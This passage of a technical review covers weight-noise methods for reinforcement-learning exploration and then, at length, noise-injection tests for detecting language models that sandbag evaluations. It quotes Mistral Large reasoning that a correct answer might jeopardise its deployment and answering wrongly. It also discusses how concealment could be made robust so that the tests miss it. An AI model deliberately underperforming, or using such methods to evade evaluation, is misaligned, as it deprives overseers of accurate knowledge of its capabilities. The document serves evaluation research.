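To see whether 3PO produces fewer uninformative groups, Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared each method with GRPO on the same questions. A method "rescues" a question if it finds at least one right answer where GRPO finds none, and "loses" it if the reverse happens. M3PO and C3PO rescued more questions than they lost throughout training. B3PO did so early on, but its lead later shrank. Polaris lost many more than it rescued, and the higher temperature often produced answers with no final result. The paper shows these counts only in a graph.

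This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that weight noise finds right answers that token sampling misses. The counts from early in training are more useful, because later the two models have learned different things and a rescue may only show that one is better at mathematics. The counts also cover the answers a method produced, so they don't show how many of C3PO's answers passed its filter. They also exclude groups in which every answer is right, although a better model will have more of these groups.

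On Olmo, C3PO was much more sensitive to the choice of λ than M3PO. C3PO scored 44.0 with λ = 10^9 and 41.4 with 10^10, which is below GRPO. With 10^8, the model collapsed and scored zero. M3PO scored between 42.9 and 43.6 at all three settings.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested C3PO with the same noise size for every weight, keeping the overall amount of noise unchanged. This version scored 42.1, again below GRPO, so the learned differences between weights seem to matter. But starting RLVR with noise sizes learned in the earlier training stage made no clear difference, perhaps because fewer than 8% of them had moved more than 10% from the starting value during that stage. A version that drew new noise for every answer and did not sample tokens was unstable, so at least in this setup, weight noise was useful alongside token sampling but could not replace it.

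C3PO needs less than 1% more computation per step than GRPO, but on mathematics each step takes 4.2 minutes instead of 2.7 because current software is slow at generating text from several models in turn. On code, C3PO reached GRPO's final score after 162 of 270 steps. If the same timings hold for code, it saved about 8% of the training time.

### Rounding as noise

Huang, Ge and colleagues first developed the method in *QeRL* (2025) to make training cheaper. It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 by rounding it to one of a few values. In their format, NVFP4, each block of 16 weights shares a scale, and each weight divided by that scale is rounded to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0237 becomes 0.02. Huang and colleagues treat the difference, −0.0037, as weight noise.

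Training uses LoRA, which keeps the rounded weights frozen and changes only a small set of added weights. The rounded model both generates the answers and receives the update, which largely avoids the mismatch that arises when a rounded model generates answers to train a full-precision one. *AIS* (2026) shows that the rounded and full-precision models can assign different probabilities to tokens even when their underlying weights are the same.

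The rounding error is the same at every step, so the learner gets only one altered model and cannot choose among several. Huang and colleagues attribute the error's benefit to flatter token probabilities, which make answers more varied. A higher temperature also flattens the probabilities, so their result is not evidence for the distinctive advantage of weight noise, which is that it can change the ranking of candidate tokens.

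They also add random noise to the scaling factors in the model's normalisation layers, and shrink it during training. The text describes a new draw for each forward pass, which would mean a new draw for each token as the model writes an answer, but the pseudocode has one draw per training step. The noise would stay fixed for a whole answer only in the pseudocode version. The table compares the results at pass@1, and its last three rows are averages over four harder mathematics tests.

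| Model and test | 16-bit LoRA | 4-bit LoRA | 4-bit LoRA, extra noise | 16-bit, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 76.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 88.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder tests | 35.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, harder tests | 40.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, harder tests | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.6 | 46.2 |

A 4-bit model that matches a 16-bit one is useful, since Huang and colleagues could train the 32B model on a single graphics processor. The evidence that rounding noise explains the 4-bit model's performance is weaker. The 4-bit runs used twice the learning rate of the 16-bit LoRA runs, which collapsed at higher rates. When both used the lower rate, the 4-bit model was only marginally ahead. Rounding may have made training more stable without helping the model explore.

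Results from the other 4-bit formats also suggest that rounding noise isn't generally good for exploration. On GSM8K, NF4 tied with 16-bit LoRA on the 3B model and scored lower on the 7B model, and MXFP4 scored lower on both. The extra random noise did better. It raised the score in four of the five rows, by 4.2 points on the 32B model, but lowered it on the 7B model's harder tests.

Rounding can also do serious harm. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-3B after GRPO. The model scored 86.9% when it was trained in 4 bits and generated answers in 16 bits. When it was trained in 16 bits and generated answers in 4 bits, it scored 78.0% in one format and 50.6% in another. This doesn't directly contradict QeRL, because the study attributes the harm to rounding activations, the network's intermediate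 values, which QeRL leaves at 16 bits. But it shows that more noise in the answers doesn't always produce useful exploration.

### Matching, repetition and the choice of k

Unlike the 2017 experiments, none of the three studies matches the size of weight noise to that of token noise. Bai and colleagues compare weight noise against the best of several temperatures, which is a reasonable substitute. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tuned both the weight-noise and token-level methods to some extent, but tried only a few settings for the token-level ones. They closely matched the number of operations the methods use, but not the time they take.

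The amount of noise also differs greatly between studies. σ starts at about 0.001 for Olmo and 0.0003 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the starting value of h that Venkatkrishna and colleagues report. Bai and colleagues used 0.004 on the same Qwen model, about 13 times as much. C3PO collapsed on Olmo at about 0.003. These numbers don't conflict, because the studies perturb different layers and correct the mismatch differently, but a good σ for one method is a poor guide to choosing σ for another.

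The studies also use different measures. Bai and colleagues find their main gains at pass@256, while the 3PO and QeRL papers report pass@1. Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that pass@k is a poor measure of exploration during training, because a model can explore well and then give up variety for a higher pass@1. That is a fair point, but it means nobody has checked whether C3PO solves problems that GRPO cannot solve in 256 attempts.

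No outside team is known to have repeated PSN-RLVR, 3PO or QeRL. The closest to a repeat of PSN-RLVR is a set of tests by Venkatkrishna and colleagues. B3PO, which also uses one noise draw per step, gained 0.8 points over GRPO on Qwen and lost 0.3 on Olmo. Noise of equal size for all weights, as in PSN-RLVR, also failed to beat GRPO on Olmo. Both results are at pass@1, where Bai and colleagues claim little benefit from fixed noise, so they don't test the claim about pass@256. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute behind 3PO, has released the code for 3PO, which should make it easier to repeat.

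Random noise may not be the best way to change the weights. *EEPO* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes them deliberately. The model writes half of a group's answers, is briefly trained to make those answers less likely, and then writes the other half. Average scores on five reasoning tests were 24% higher than GRPO's on Qwen2.5-3B, 33% higher on Llama 3.2 3B and 10% higher on Qwen3-8B-Base. These are relative gains, on different models and tests from C3PO's, so they can't be compared with its gains of one or two points. A direct comparison would show whether the randomness itself is useful, or whether any temporary change to the weights that produces different answers would be enough.

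## Weight noise on models that underperform on purpose

A tester can also use weight noise without training the model. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Tice and colleagues add noise to the weights of a finished model that may be failing a test on purpose, and check whether its score goes up. The tester needs access to the weights and the correct answers to the test, but not a password or a better prompt.

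The reasoning goes back to a shorter 2024 workshop version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, in which Tice, Kreer and colleagues suggested that deliberate underperformance adds complexity to a model's behavior and may be less stable than the underlying ability. A model that fails on purpose has to do something extra, such as working out the right answer and then avoiding it. If weight noise disrupts this extra step before it ruins the ability, the score rises.

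In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% at full ability and 20% when it underperforms on purpose. A certain amount of weight noise lowers its full-ability score to 75% and stops the underperformance in 40% of draws. Its average score is then 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 20 = 42%, more than double its score without noise. The same noise lowers the score of an honest model with the same ability by 5 points. Much more noise destroys the ability in both models, so the underperforming model's score first rises and then falls as σ grows.

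### Sweeping the noise scale

Nobody knows in advance how much noise will disrupt the underperformance without destroying the ability. Plappert and colleagues solved a similar problem by adjusting σ until the noisy policy was a set distance from the clean one. Tice and colleagues try a whole range instead. They raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and run five trials with different random noise. The result is the improvement ratio,

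φ = m/b,

where m is the best score under any noise setting and b is the score without noise. A model that goes from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2.

The sweep covers a wide range of noise levels. The formula for a linear policy implies that in a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1, the noise shifts each output by about 64σ, which is 0.0064 at the first step of the sweep and 0.64 at the last. RandOpt found its helpful perturbations with σ between 0.001 and 0.003. The sweep tests 21 noise levels in that range and goes well beyond it.

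Since σ = 0 is part of the sweep, the ratio of a normal model should not fall below 1, and chance will usually push it a little higher. Suppose weight noise has no effect on a model's true accuracy of 60%, but each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores would typically be about 65%, for a ratio of 1.08. The ratio also can't be higher than 1/b, because no score can exceed 100%. A model that starts at 80% can't have a ratio above 1.25, however much ability it was holding back.

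Comparing an underperforming model with a normal one solves much of the first problem, since luck helps both. The second problem remains because the two models start from different scores.

### Three ways to make a model fail

Tice and colleagues produced underperformance in three ways. The simplest is to instruct the model in the prompt to do badly. The normal and underperforming conditions then use the same weights and differ only in the prompt.

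The second is password-locking, which builds the underperformance into the weights. This should be a harder test for the method than an instruction, because training can spread the tendency to fail over many weights.

The third setup is closest to the case that worries evaluators. The prompt asks the model to do its best, but a note gives it a reason to fail. If the model then does badly, nobody told it to, although someone still wrote a situation in which failing makes sense.

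### Ratios from 1.18 to 10.29

The tests included multiple-choice questions and GSM8K. The models ranged from small ones to a 70-billion-parameter model and Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters. The underperforming models had improvement ratios from 1.18 to 10.29.

To judge how much ability the noise recovered, you need the scores as well as the ratio, and ideally the same model's score when it is trying. Because a score can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the model scored below 10% without noise. It could mean a rise from 9% to 93% or from 2% to 21%, and the first would be a much larger recovery. A ratio of 1.18 could mean a rise from 50% to 59%, which could be luck on a short test, or from 84% to 99%, which would be nearly complete recovery.

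A password-locked DeepSeek model had a ratio of 5.0 on GSM8K, so its score without noise was at most about 20%. Tice and colleagues give this ratio a standard error of 1.67, but the p-values they print for the GSM8K tests fit the numbers in brackets only if these are standard deviations. The standard error over five trials would then be 1.67/√5, or 0.75, and the ratio would differ from 1 with p ≈ 0.006. If 1.67 were the standard error, the improvement would be much less certain, with p ≈ 0.07. Both p-values for DeepSeek are rough, because they assume that an unaffected model would have an expected ratio of 1, when luck makes it slightly higher.

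The sweep for a locked Mistral model covered noise scales from 0 to 0.001, a tenth of the usual range. A shorter sweep makes the best score less likely to be inflated by chance, but this one also leaves out the noise scales at which RandOpt worked best. The model's ratio is therefore not directly comparable with those from the full sweep.

In their conference abstract, Tice and colleagues call the difference between normal and underperforming models a reliable signal that works for any model. Their results give some support to the claim that it works for any model, since they cover several architectures, sizes and ways of producing underperformance, which is more than most elicitation studies do. The claim that it is reliable is harder to justify, because Taylor and colleagues later got weaker and less dependable results on models built to be harder to detect.

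### Mistral Large and the reason to fail

The test with the note used Mistral Large and 30 problems. The model got 66.6% of them right without noise and reached 100% with noise. The improvement ratio was 1.515 when the model had a reason to fail, compared with 1.075 in the control condition, where it had none.

The model in the control condition apparently went from 28 right answers out of 30 to 30, and the model with a reason to fail went from 20 to 30. The starting scores would be 93.3% and 66.7%. Dropping the decimals and dividing 100 by 93 and 66 gives the same ratios to three decimal places, 1.075 and 1.515.

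Both conditions reached the maximum score, so the two ratios differ only because the starting scores differed. This result would be expected if noise removed the underperformance without affecting the ability. But because neither condition could score higher, the test can't show how much more the noise might have helped with harder problems.

With only 30 problems, a perfect score could be partly luck. If the noisy model still had a two-thirds chance on the average problem, and its answers varied independently, it would get all 30 right at most once in about 190,000 runs. Luck would then be an implausible explanation even if the perfect score was the best of 500 noisy runs. The case is less clear if the score of 20 was itself unlucky. With a true accuracy of 80%, about one run in 800 would be perfect, and 500 runs would have a 46% chance of including at least one. But a model with that accuracy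 would get 20 or fewer right only about 6% of the time, so a real effect is the better explanation. Repeating the test on several hundred new problems would give much firmer evidence. In the control condition, a model with 93% accuracy would get all 30 right in about one run in eight, so luck alone could explain the small gain there.

The noise also changed the model's written reasoning. Noise could raise the score by stopping the model from deciding to fail, or by making it bad at carrying out that decision. The change in reasoning suggests that the noise affected the decision, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its answer.

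However, the underperformance depends on a single phrase in the prompt, so it may be unusually easy for noise to disrupt. Underperformance learned over a long period of training might be harder to disrupt. The result shows that noise can recover ability from a model that nobody told to fail, but it comes from one model in one carefully worded situation.

### A classifier, single trials and cost

Tice and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from a model's response to noise whether the model was underperforming on purpose. This gives a tester a verdict rather than only a curve of scores. The classifier was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

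Keeping some models out of the classifier's training data is sensible, because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise individual models. It doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a kind of underperformance that was missing from its training examples. Flags are also less reliable when sandbagging is rare. If the classifier misclassifies 4% of honest models and 4% of sandbagging models, and one model in a hundred is sandbagging, then among 1,000 models it will correctly flag about 10 and falsely flag about 40, so only about one flagged model in five would be sandbagging. A flag would then be a reason to investigate, perhaps by training the model on good answers.

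Single trials succeeded 82% of the time, so a tester often needs only one. If failures were independent, all five trials in a set would fail in about one of every 5,300 sets. They probably aren't independent, because noise will affect some models less than others, and for those models a sixth trial may be no more useful than the first.

The best score kept rising as Tice and colleagues tried more random seeds, up to 100. This may be because some draws disrupt the underperformance more cleanly than others, but part of the rise comes from picking the best of more draws. If the scores varied only by chance and followed a bell curve, the best of 5 would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A tester can check how much of the rise is real by retesting the best draws on new questions, as Gan and Isola did.

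The method needs no gradients or training, but it needs many answers. With 100 noise levels and five trials at each, it requires 500 noisy runs of the test, compared with one run for an ordinary evaluation. That would mean 15,000 answers on the 30 problems given to Mistral Large, and half a million on a test of 1,000 questions. This is practical for short multiple-choice answers, but for tasks in which a model works for hours with tools, even one trial at each noise level would take a lot of computation. A tester could avoid most of that computation by trying fewer, more widely spaced noise levels, but might miss a narrow range in which noise helps.

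### Low-rank noise and a missing factor of eight

In a very large model, even adding the noise is inconvenient. A single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, each of which needs its own random number. Tice and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut based on LoRA. They leave the original matrix W alone and add the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, this takes 65,536 random numbers, 256 times fewer. The product is a full-sized matrix, but it has rank 8, which means that it responds to only eight independent directions of the input.

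The paper calls this equivalent to adding noise directly. For the two to match even in size, each entry of BA must have standard deviation σ. One entry is the sum of r terms,

(BA)_ij = B_i1 A_1j + B_i2 A_2j + … + B_ir A_rj.

If all the entries of A and B are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, each term has variance s⁴. The sum has variance r·s⁴ and standard deviation √r·s². Setting this equal to σ gives

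s = √σ / r^(1/4).

For σ = 0.001 and r = 8, the entries of A and B should have a standard deviation s of about 0.019. The appendix uses an assumed scaling, with no check on the size of the product of A and B, and its formulas give that product a standard deviation of rσ, which is 8σ. Entries with a standard deviation of r^(1/4)·√σ, or 0.053, would produce exactly this factor, because √σ is then multiplied by the fourth root of r when it should be divided by it.

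The software may have cancelled the error. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) explains that standard LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r, where α is a number the user chooses. With α = 1 and r = 8, this factor is 1/8 and the noise has the intended size. With α = 8, the factor is 1 and the noise stays eight times too large. Tice and colleagues don't state their α in the paper, so we can't tell from the formulas alone how much noise the models received.

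Even at the right size, low-rank noise concentrates its effect in eight directions of the input, while direct noise spreads the same total over every direction. The table compares them for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at σ = 0.001. The last column shows the largest change the noise can make to an input of length 1. The figures come from standard results about random matrices.

| Noise | Random numbers | Standard deviation of each weight change | Largest effect on an input of length 1 |
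|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16.8 million | 0.001 | about 0.13 |
| Low-rank, correct scaling | 65,536 | 0.001 | about 1.5 |
| Low-rank, appendix formulas with no further scaling | 65,536 | 0.008 | about 12 |

With correct scaling, the average effect on a randomly chosen input is the same for direct and low-rank noise. But low-rank noise affects some inputs much more than others, and has no effect on an input at right angles to all eight directions. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes low-rank noise better or worse at disrupting underperformance. If a few directions inside the model control the underperformance, low-rank noise will miss them in most draws and disrupt them strongly in a few, so the results would vary more between trials.

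The factor of eight doesn't invalidate a high improvement ratio, because the model's score still went up, whatever the true size of the noise. The factor matters more when low-rank noise appears not to work. If the factor was present, a sweep labelled 0 to 0.01 really ran from 0 to 0.08 in steps of 0.0008. Only two of those steps, at 0.0016 and 0.0024, fall in the range where RandOpt found its useful perturbations, so the sweep could have missed a narrow peak and understated the ratio. It would also be a mistake to reuse a good σ from a low-rank experiment for direct noise, or to plot the two curves on the same axis. The mismatch would also affect a classifier trained on both kinds of noise if its inputs included the noise levels as well as the scores.

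### Noise against locked Mistral models

An independent comparison found weight noise much less effective on models trained to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* used it as a baseline on password-locked Mistral models, and their accuracy under noise was only about 15 to 16%. Results from the locked DeepSeek model may therefore not generalise. Different locked models may hide their ability in different ways, and the details of the training probably matter as much as whether the model has a password.

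The same study also tried a less random kind of damage on models prompted to underperform. It looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. For each of four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, it measured how strongly the activity of every pair of heads varied together over 400 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It did this once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt that rewarded wrong answers. Heads that normally worked as a group became less connected when the model was underperforming.

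It then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections by setting their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off equally many random heads did on average, for all four models and all four methods of sorting the heads into groups. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Switching off random heads from the same layers, or random heads with similar numbers of connections, also worked less well.

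So some kinds of damage disrupted the underperformance more than others, and targeting the damage helped. But to find the right attention heads, the tester has to record the model both when it is honest and when it is underperforming. An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging usually has only one of these recordings and doesn't know which. Testing with random noise doesn't require this comparison, so it is still a good first test even if a targeted method recovers more.

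### A small reproduction with Qwen

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small reproduction done as a final project for ARENA, a course in AI safety research. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the first 350 questions of GSM8K under two prompts. One prompt described the model as a talented mathematician, and the other told it to be much less capable at mathematics than normal. Both told it to reason step by step before giving a final answer.

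The author added noise to every weight, using 10 random seeds and 5 noise levels, and tested each noisy model with both prompts. For some seeds, noise considerably raised the underperforming model's score, so the main effect appeared again with a different model and test. The post graphs the scores but doesn't report an average gain.

The paper also reports that when the model underperformed, it most often ignored the instruction to reason and wrote only a final answer, which was little more than a guess. Among the noisy models prompted to underperform, skipping the reasoning more often correlated strongly with lower scores. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped the reasoning at any noise level.

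This suggests that much of the gain comes from getting the model to start reasoning. Whether it does depends largely on the first token or two of its answer, and a small change to the weights can alter which token ranks first there. Once the model starts reasoning, it can rely on its ordinary ability, so the noise doesn't have to repair the calculation itself. If this explanation is right, a tester could probably recover much of the same performance without noise by writing the first few words of the reasoning and letting the model continue. This is worth trying before concluding that a model needs weight noise to reveal its ability.

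The post gives two examples of what may be subtler tactics. One involves a word problem in which a sea monster eats one ship every hundred years for three hundred years. Each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and the total is 847. The right equation is x + 2x + 4x = 847, so the first ship had 121 people. The underperforming model assumed a ship every year and added up 300 terms. The mistake could be deliberate, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model also makes mistakes like this when it is trying.

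In the other example, a shopper buys 2 pounds of cheddar for $10, cream cheese at half the cheddar's price, and cold cuts at twice the cheddar's price. With the normal prompt, the model used the cheddar's price per pound, $5, and got $2.50 for the cream cheese and $10 for the cold cuts. With the underperforming prompt, it used the full $10 and got $5 and $20. The author suggests that the underperforming model exploited the ambiguous wording, but describes this as speculation.

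In some cases a little noise made the underperforming model worse, and a larger amount of the same noise made it better. If this is right, a tester who sees the score fall at one small σ should also try larger values. This assumes that the program scaled up the same random numbers at each level instead of drawing new ones, and the author was not completely certain that it did. If it drew new ones, the score could have fallen and then risen just because one draw was unlucky and a later one was lucky.

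The author also found that small changes to the prompt's wording determined whether the model underperformed. Mistral Large showed the same sensitivity in a very different setting.

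## What a higher score under noise does and does not show

Tice and colleagues treat a large rise in score under noise as a sign of sandbagging. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Noise does not substantially improve a model that is already doing its best.
2. Noise can break a model's concealment before it breaks the ability underneath.
3. A large improvement therefore indicates concealment.

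Tice and colleagues allow for very rare exceptions to the first premise. They also think a large rise in score is so distinctive that an auditor doesn't need an honest model for comparison, which auditors would rarely have.

"Concealment" combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the ability exists, meaning that the weights support a better score than the model got on the ordinary test. The second is that a developer, an instruction or the model's own reasoning caused it to be withheld.

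A higher score under noise can be good evidence that an ability exists, because random numbers contain no information about the test. Picking the best of 500 noisy runs adds at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of information. An answer key for 100 four-option questions takes 200 bits. If a large rise also appears on new questions, nearly all of it must come from what the weights already contained. But 9 bits are enough to pick out a model that just uses the right answer format, which is a much less interesting discovery than a hidden skill.

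### Models that are already doing their best

Most results with honest models fit the claim that noise does not help them. On multiple-choice tests, Tice and colleagues' normally prompted models had improvement ratios between 1.00 and 1.07. The two locked models had ratios of 1.00 and 1.01 when the password was in the prompt. The highest ratio for an honest model was 1.14, for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, with a standard error of 0.08. The lowest for an underperforming model was 1.18, for the same Llama model on a test of hazardous knowledge. Without an honest model for comparison, a threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between these two ratios.

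RandOpt's random perturbations also improved ordinary models, partly by correcting the format of their answers. Whether this refutes the premise depends on what "doing its best" means. If any model that conceals nothing counts as doing its best, the premise is false. If a model that formats its answers badly is not doing its best, the premise can still hold, but a higher score then shows only that the test elicited the model's abilities poorly. Taylor and colleagues found the same ambiguity in practice and concluded that their noise test does not distinguish sandbagging from innocent failures of elicitation.

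A large rise in score under noise can make it likely that a model has more ability than the test showed, without making it likely that the model was concealing that ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 models conceal an ability, 200 do badly because of a poor prompt or format, and 750 perform at their best. Suppose noise produces a large rise in 80% of the first group, 30% of the second and 2% of the third. That makes 40, 60 and 15 models, or 115 in total. Of these, 87% have more ability than the test showed, but only 35% were concealing it.

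A tester needs evidence besides the score to show that a model withheld an ability. In the test that gave Mistral Large a reason to fail, this evidence came from the model's written reasoning. In one randomly chosen wrong answer, the model wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give an incorrect one. In the two noisy runs that scored 100%, the model never mentioned the incentive. The written reasoning supports the claim of withholding much more directly than the improvement ratio does.

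### Rising to the level of guessing

Suppose a model told to fail gets 5% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Noise then damages it so badly that it picks letters at random and gets 25%. The improvement ratio is 5, but the rise doesn't show any ability.

The starting score is more informative. A score so far below chance suggests that the model knew the answers and avoided them, so there was evidence of ability before anyone added noise. But a model could also score 5% because it mostly failed to name a letter. Noise could then raise the score to 25% by making the model answer with a letter, and neither score would be evidence of knowledge.

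*Below-Chance Blindness* reports results that show how the ratio can mislead. Its questions had ten options, so guessing gives 10%. Qwen 2.5 7B normally got 54.6% of the economics questions right, but only 2.4% when told to pick the least likely answer. Noise that made this model guess at random would give a ratio of 4.2, and noise that fully restored its ability would give about 23. A tester who saw only the 4.2 might mistake random guessing for a large recovery of ability.

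When the prompt simply asked for deliberate underperformance, none of the three models in the study fell below chance in any subject. Llama 3 8B answered E or F 58% of the time. When a model favours certain letters, its score depends partly on how often those letters are correct. If noise changed the letter a model mostly picks from one that is right on 20% of the questions to one that is right on 30%, the ratio could reach 1.5 even if the model had no ability to answer them. Shuffling the options for each question prevents this. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), uses shuffling to check whether a model's choices follow the letter or the content.

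Whether guessing could explain Tice and colleagues' results depends on the models' starting scores. On most multiple-choice tests, they told the Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models to get about three quarters of the answers wrong. A model that obeyed would already score 25%, so guessing would not raise its score. They told the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong, which leaves more room for guessing to help. Phi-3-medium had the highest ratio of best score to starting score, 10.286, on a science test of 100 questions. That ratio is an average over five tests. If all five started from the same score, that score must have been 7 right answers, and the average best score 72. Guessing would have raised the score to 25, a ratio of 3.6, so this result shows ability. The same model's ratio of 2.58 on hazardous knowledge is less clear, because it could mean a rise from 30% to 77% or a rise from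 10% to 26%, which guessing could produce.

A smaller experiment is the best evidence against guessing as a general explanation. Tice and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to get at most x% of the science questions right, for increasing values of x. Its score followed x up to its normal level of about 75%. At every x they tried below 70, noise improved the score by more than 10%. When x is 50, a model that started guessing would score lower, so guessing can't explain the improvement.

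On a multiple-choice test, the best noisy score should be well above what guessing could produce, however low the starting score was. With 100 four-option questions and 500 noisy runs, the best run would score about 39% by guessing alone.

Open-ended mathematics largely avoids the problem. A GSM8K answer is a number that takes several steps to work out, so a model that guesses gets almost everything wrong. Noise that only destroyed the model's ability could not raise its score from 5% to 60%. But small numbers recur as answers, and a few lucky guesses matter if the starting score is close to zero, since a rise from 1 right answer to 3 triples the score.

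### The best of many scores

Luck also inflates the improvement ratio, by an amount that depends on the length of the test. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% at every noise level and each score comes from 100 questions. The standard deviation of a score is then

√(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 4.6 percentage points.

The best of 100 independent scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 81%. That gives a ratio of 1.16 for a model that noise does not affect. Five trials would give 500 scores, with a best of about 83% and a ratio of 1.19.

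The real inflation is smaller because every run uses the same questions, and a little noise leaves most answers unchanged. Suppose the model always gets 60 of the questions right and 20 wrong, and the noise gives it an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. The average is still 70%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points. The best of 100 scores is about 75%, for a ratio of 1.08. The honest models' ratios on multiple-choice tests are at most 1.07, much closer to 1.08 than to 1.16.

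As with RandOpt, the remedy is to retest on questions that weren't used to pick the best run. The tester records that run's random seed and σ, recreates the same perturbation, and runs both the perturbed and the original model on the new questions. This takes two runs, compared with 500 for the sweep. If the high score was luck, the perturbed model's score will fall to the original's level.

The tester can make the comparison more precise by counting only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose that, out of 400 new questions, the perturbed model alone is right on 60 and the original alone is right on 20. If the perturbation made no difference, the perturbed model would be expected to get about 40 of those 80, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Its actual count of 60 is about 4.5 standard deviations higher, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. Retesting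 does not rule out a formatting effect, since a perturbation that fixes the format will do so on new questions too.

### Many small disturbances

The second premise, that noise can disrupt a model's concealment of an ability before it disrupts the ability itself, is true of at least some models, because Tice and colleagues observed this. It is less clear why it happens or how often it will happen in untested models.

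One tempting explanation is that noise pushes the model back to where it was before it learned to conceal. The geometry makes this very unlikely. For a model with 8 billion weights and σ = 0.001, the whole perturbation has length

0.001 × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 89,

but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only 0.001. Suppose that training a model to conceal an ability moved each weight by 0.0001. The total move has length 8.9, and a typical draw of noise changes the model's position along that line by about 0.01% of the distance. It is as likely to go further away as to go back.

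Noise must therefore act through very many small disturbances that add up. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random and targeted changes to the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When the weights moved in random directions, scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests stayed almost exactly the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The paper calls the flat region a basin. When the weights moved in the most damaging direction that a search could find, the models had lost all these abilities by the smallest distance tested.

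### Which behaviour breaks first

A standard approximation gives one possible account. Let L be a loss that measures how badly a network performs some behaviour, with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H. For small noise ε,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε.

The gradient term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to go one way as the other. In the last term, the products of different weights' noise also average to zero, and each weight's squared noise averages σ². This leaves

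E[L(θ + ε)] ≈ L(θ) + ½σ²·tr(H),

where tr(H), the sum of H's diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions. The same noise does more harm to a behaviour with more total curvature.

The same calculation applies separately to concealment and to the ability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each behaviour fails once its own loss has risen by 0.5. If the total curvature is 4 million for concealment and 250,000 for the ability, concealment fails at σ = 0.0005 and the ability fails at σ = 0.002. Between these values the model scores well. If the two curvatures were equal, both would fail together and the score would never rise, even though the model was concealing something. In general, concealment fails first if the ratio of its curvature to the loss increase at which it fails is larger than the same ratio for the ability.

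This is a hypothesis, and the formula holds only for small noise and on average over draws. The hypothesis is plausible because developers usually add concealment late and with little training, while general abilities develop over a very long period. Chen and colleagues found that basins widen during a model's initial training and that later training creates narrower basins for more specific behaviour.

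The evidence is mixed, however, on whether noise disrupts concealment before ability. Of the behaviours that Chen and colleagues tested, refusing harmful requests is most like concealment, because late training makes the model hold back something it could do. In their Mistral model, refusals failed with much less noise than general knowledge did, as they should if the hypothesis is right. In Llama and Qwen, refusals withstood as much noise as general knowledge did, and Qwen still averaged at least 90% on safety at σ = 0.003. Coding ability was more fragile than general knowledge in both of these models, so on a coding test the noise could destroy the ability before it disrupts the concealment.

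Tice and colleagues raise a similar concern that harder tests may depend on more fragile abilities. A single noise trial on an underperforming model gave a higher ratio than every trial on its honest counterpart 96% of the time on the science test, but only 58% on GSM8K. The best noise level also varied widely. On a general knowledge test, it was 0.0004 for Mistral 7B and 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B. The hypothesis is consistent with such differences, since curvature can differ between models, but it doesn't predict them without measurements.

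No one appears to have published a measurement of the curvature of sandbagging itself. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which means training a model to suppress what it learned from particular texts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, moved the weights of an unlearned model along two random directions. The loss that measures forgetting rose much faster than the loss on material the model was supposed to keep. This is what the hypothesis predicts for a suppressed ability, but it comes from one case study on a set of news articles.

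Another unlearning study is less encouraging. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared adding random vectors to the activations of unlearned models with adding a vector designed to reverse the unlearning. The random vectors recovered some forgotten knowledge, but much less than the designed vector, and less consistently. Noise in the activations may behave differently from noise in the weights, so this result isn't conclusive either.

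A developer could also make concealment harder to disrupt with noise. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with random noise in its weights and found that its basin became much wider. The same technique would probably work on a model trained to conceal an ability, so a score that never rises under noise is weak evidence that a model isn't hiding one.

### Rounding and unlearned knowledge

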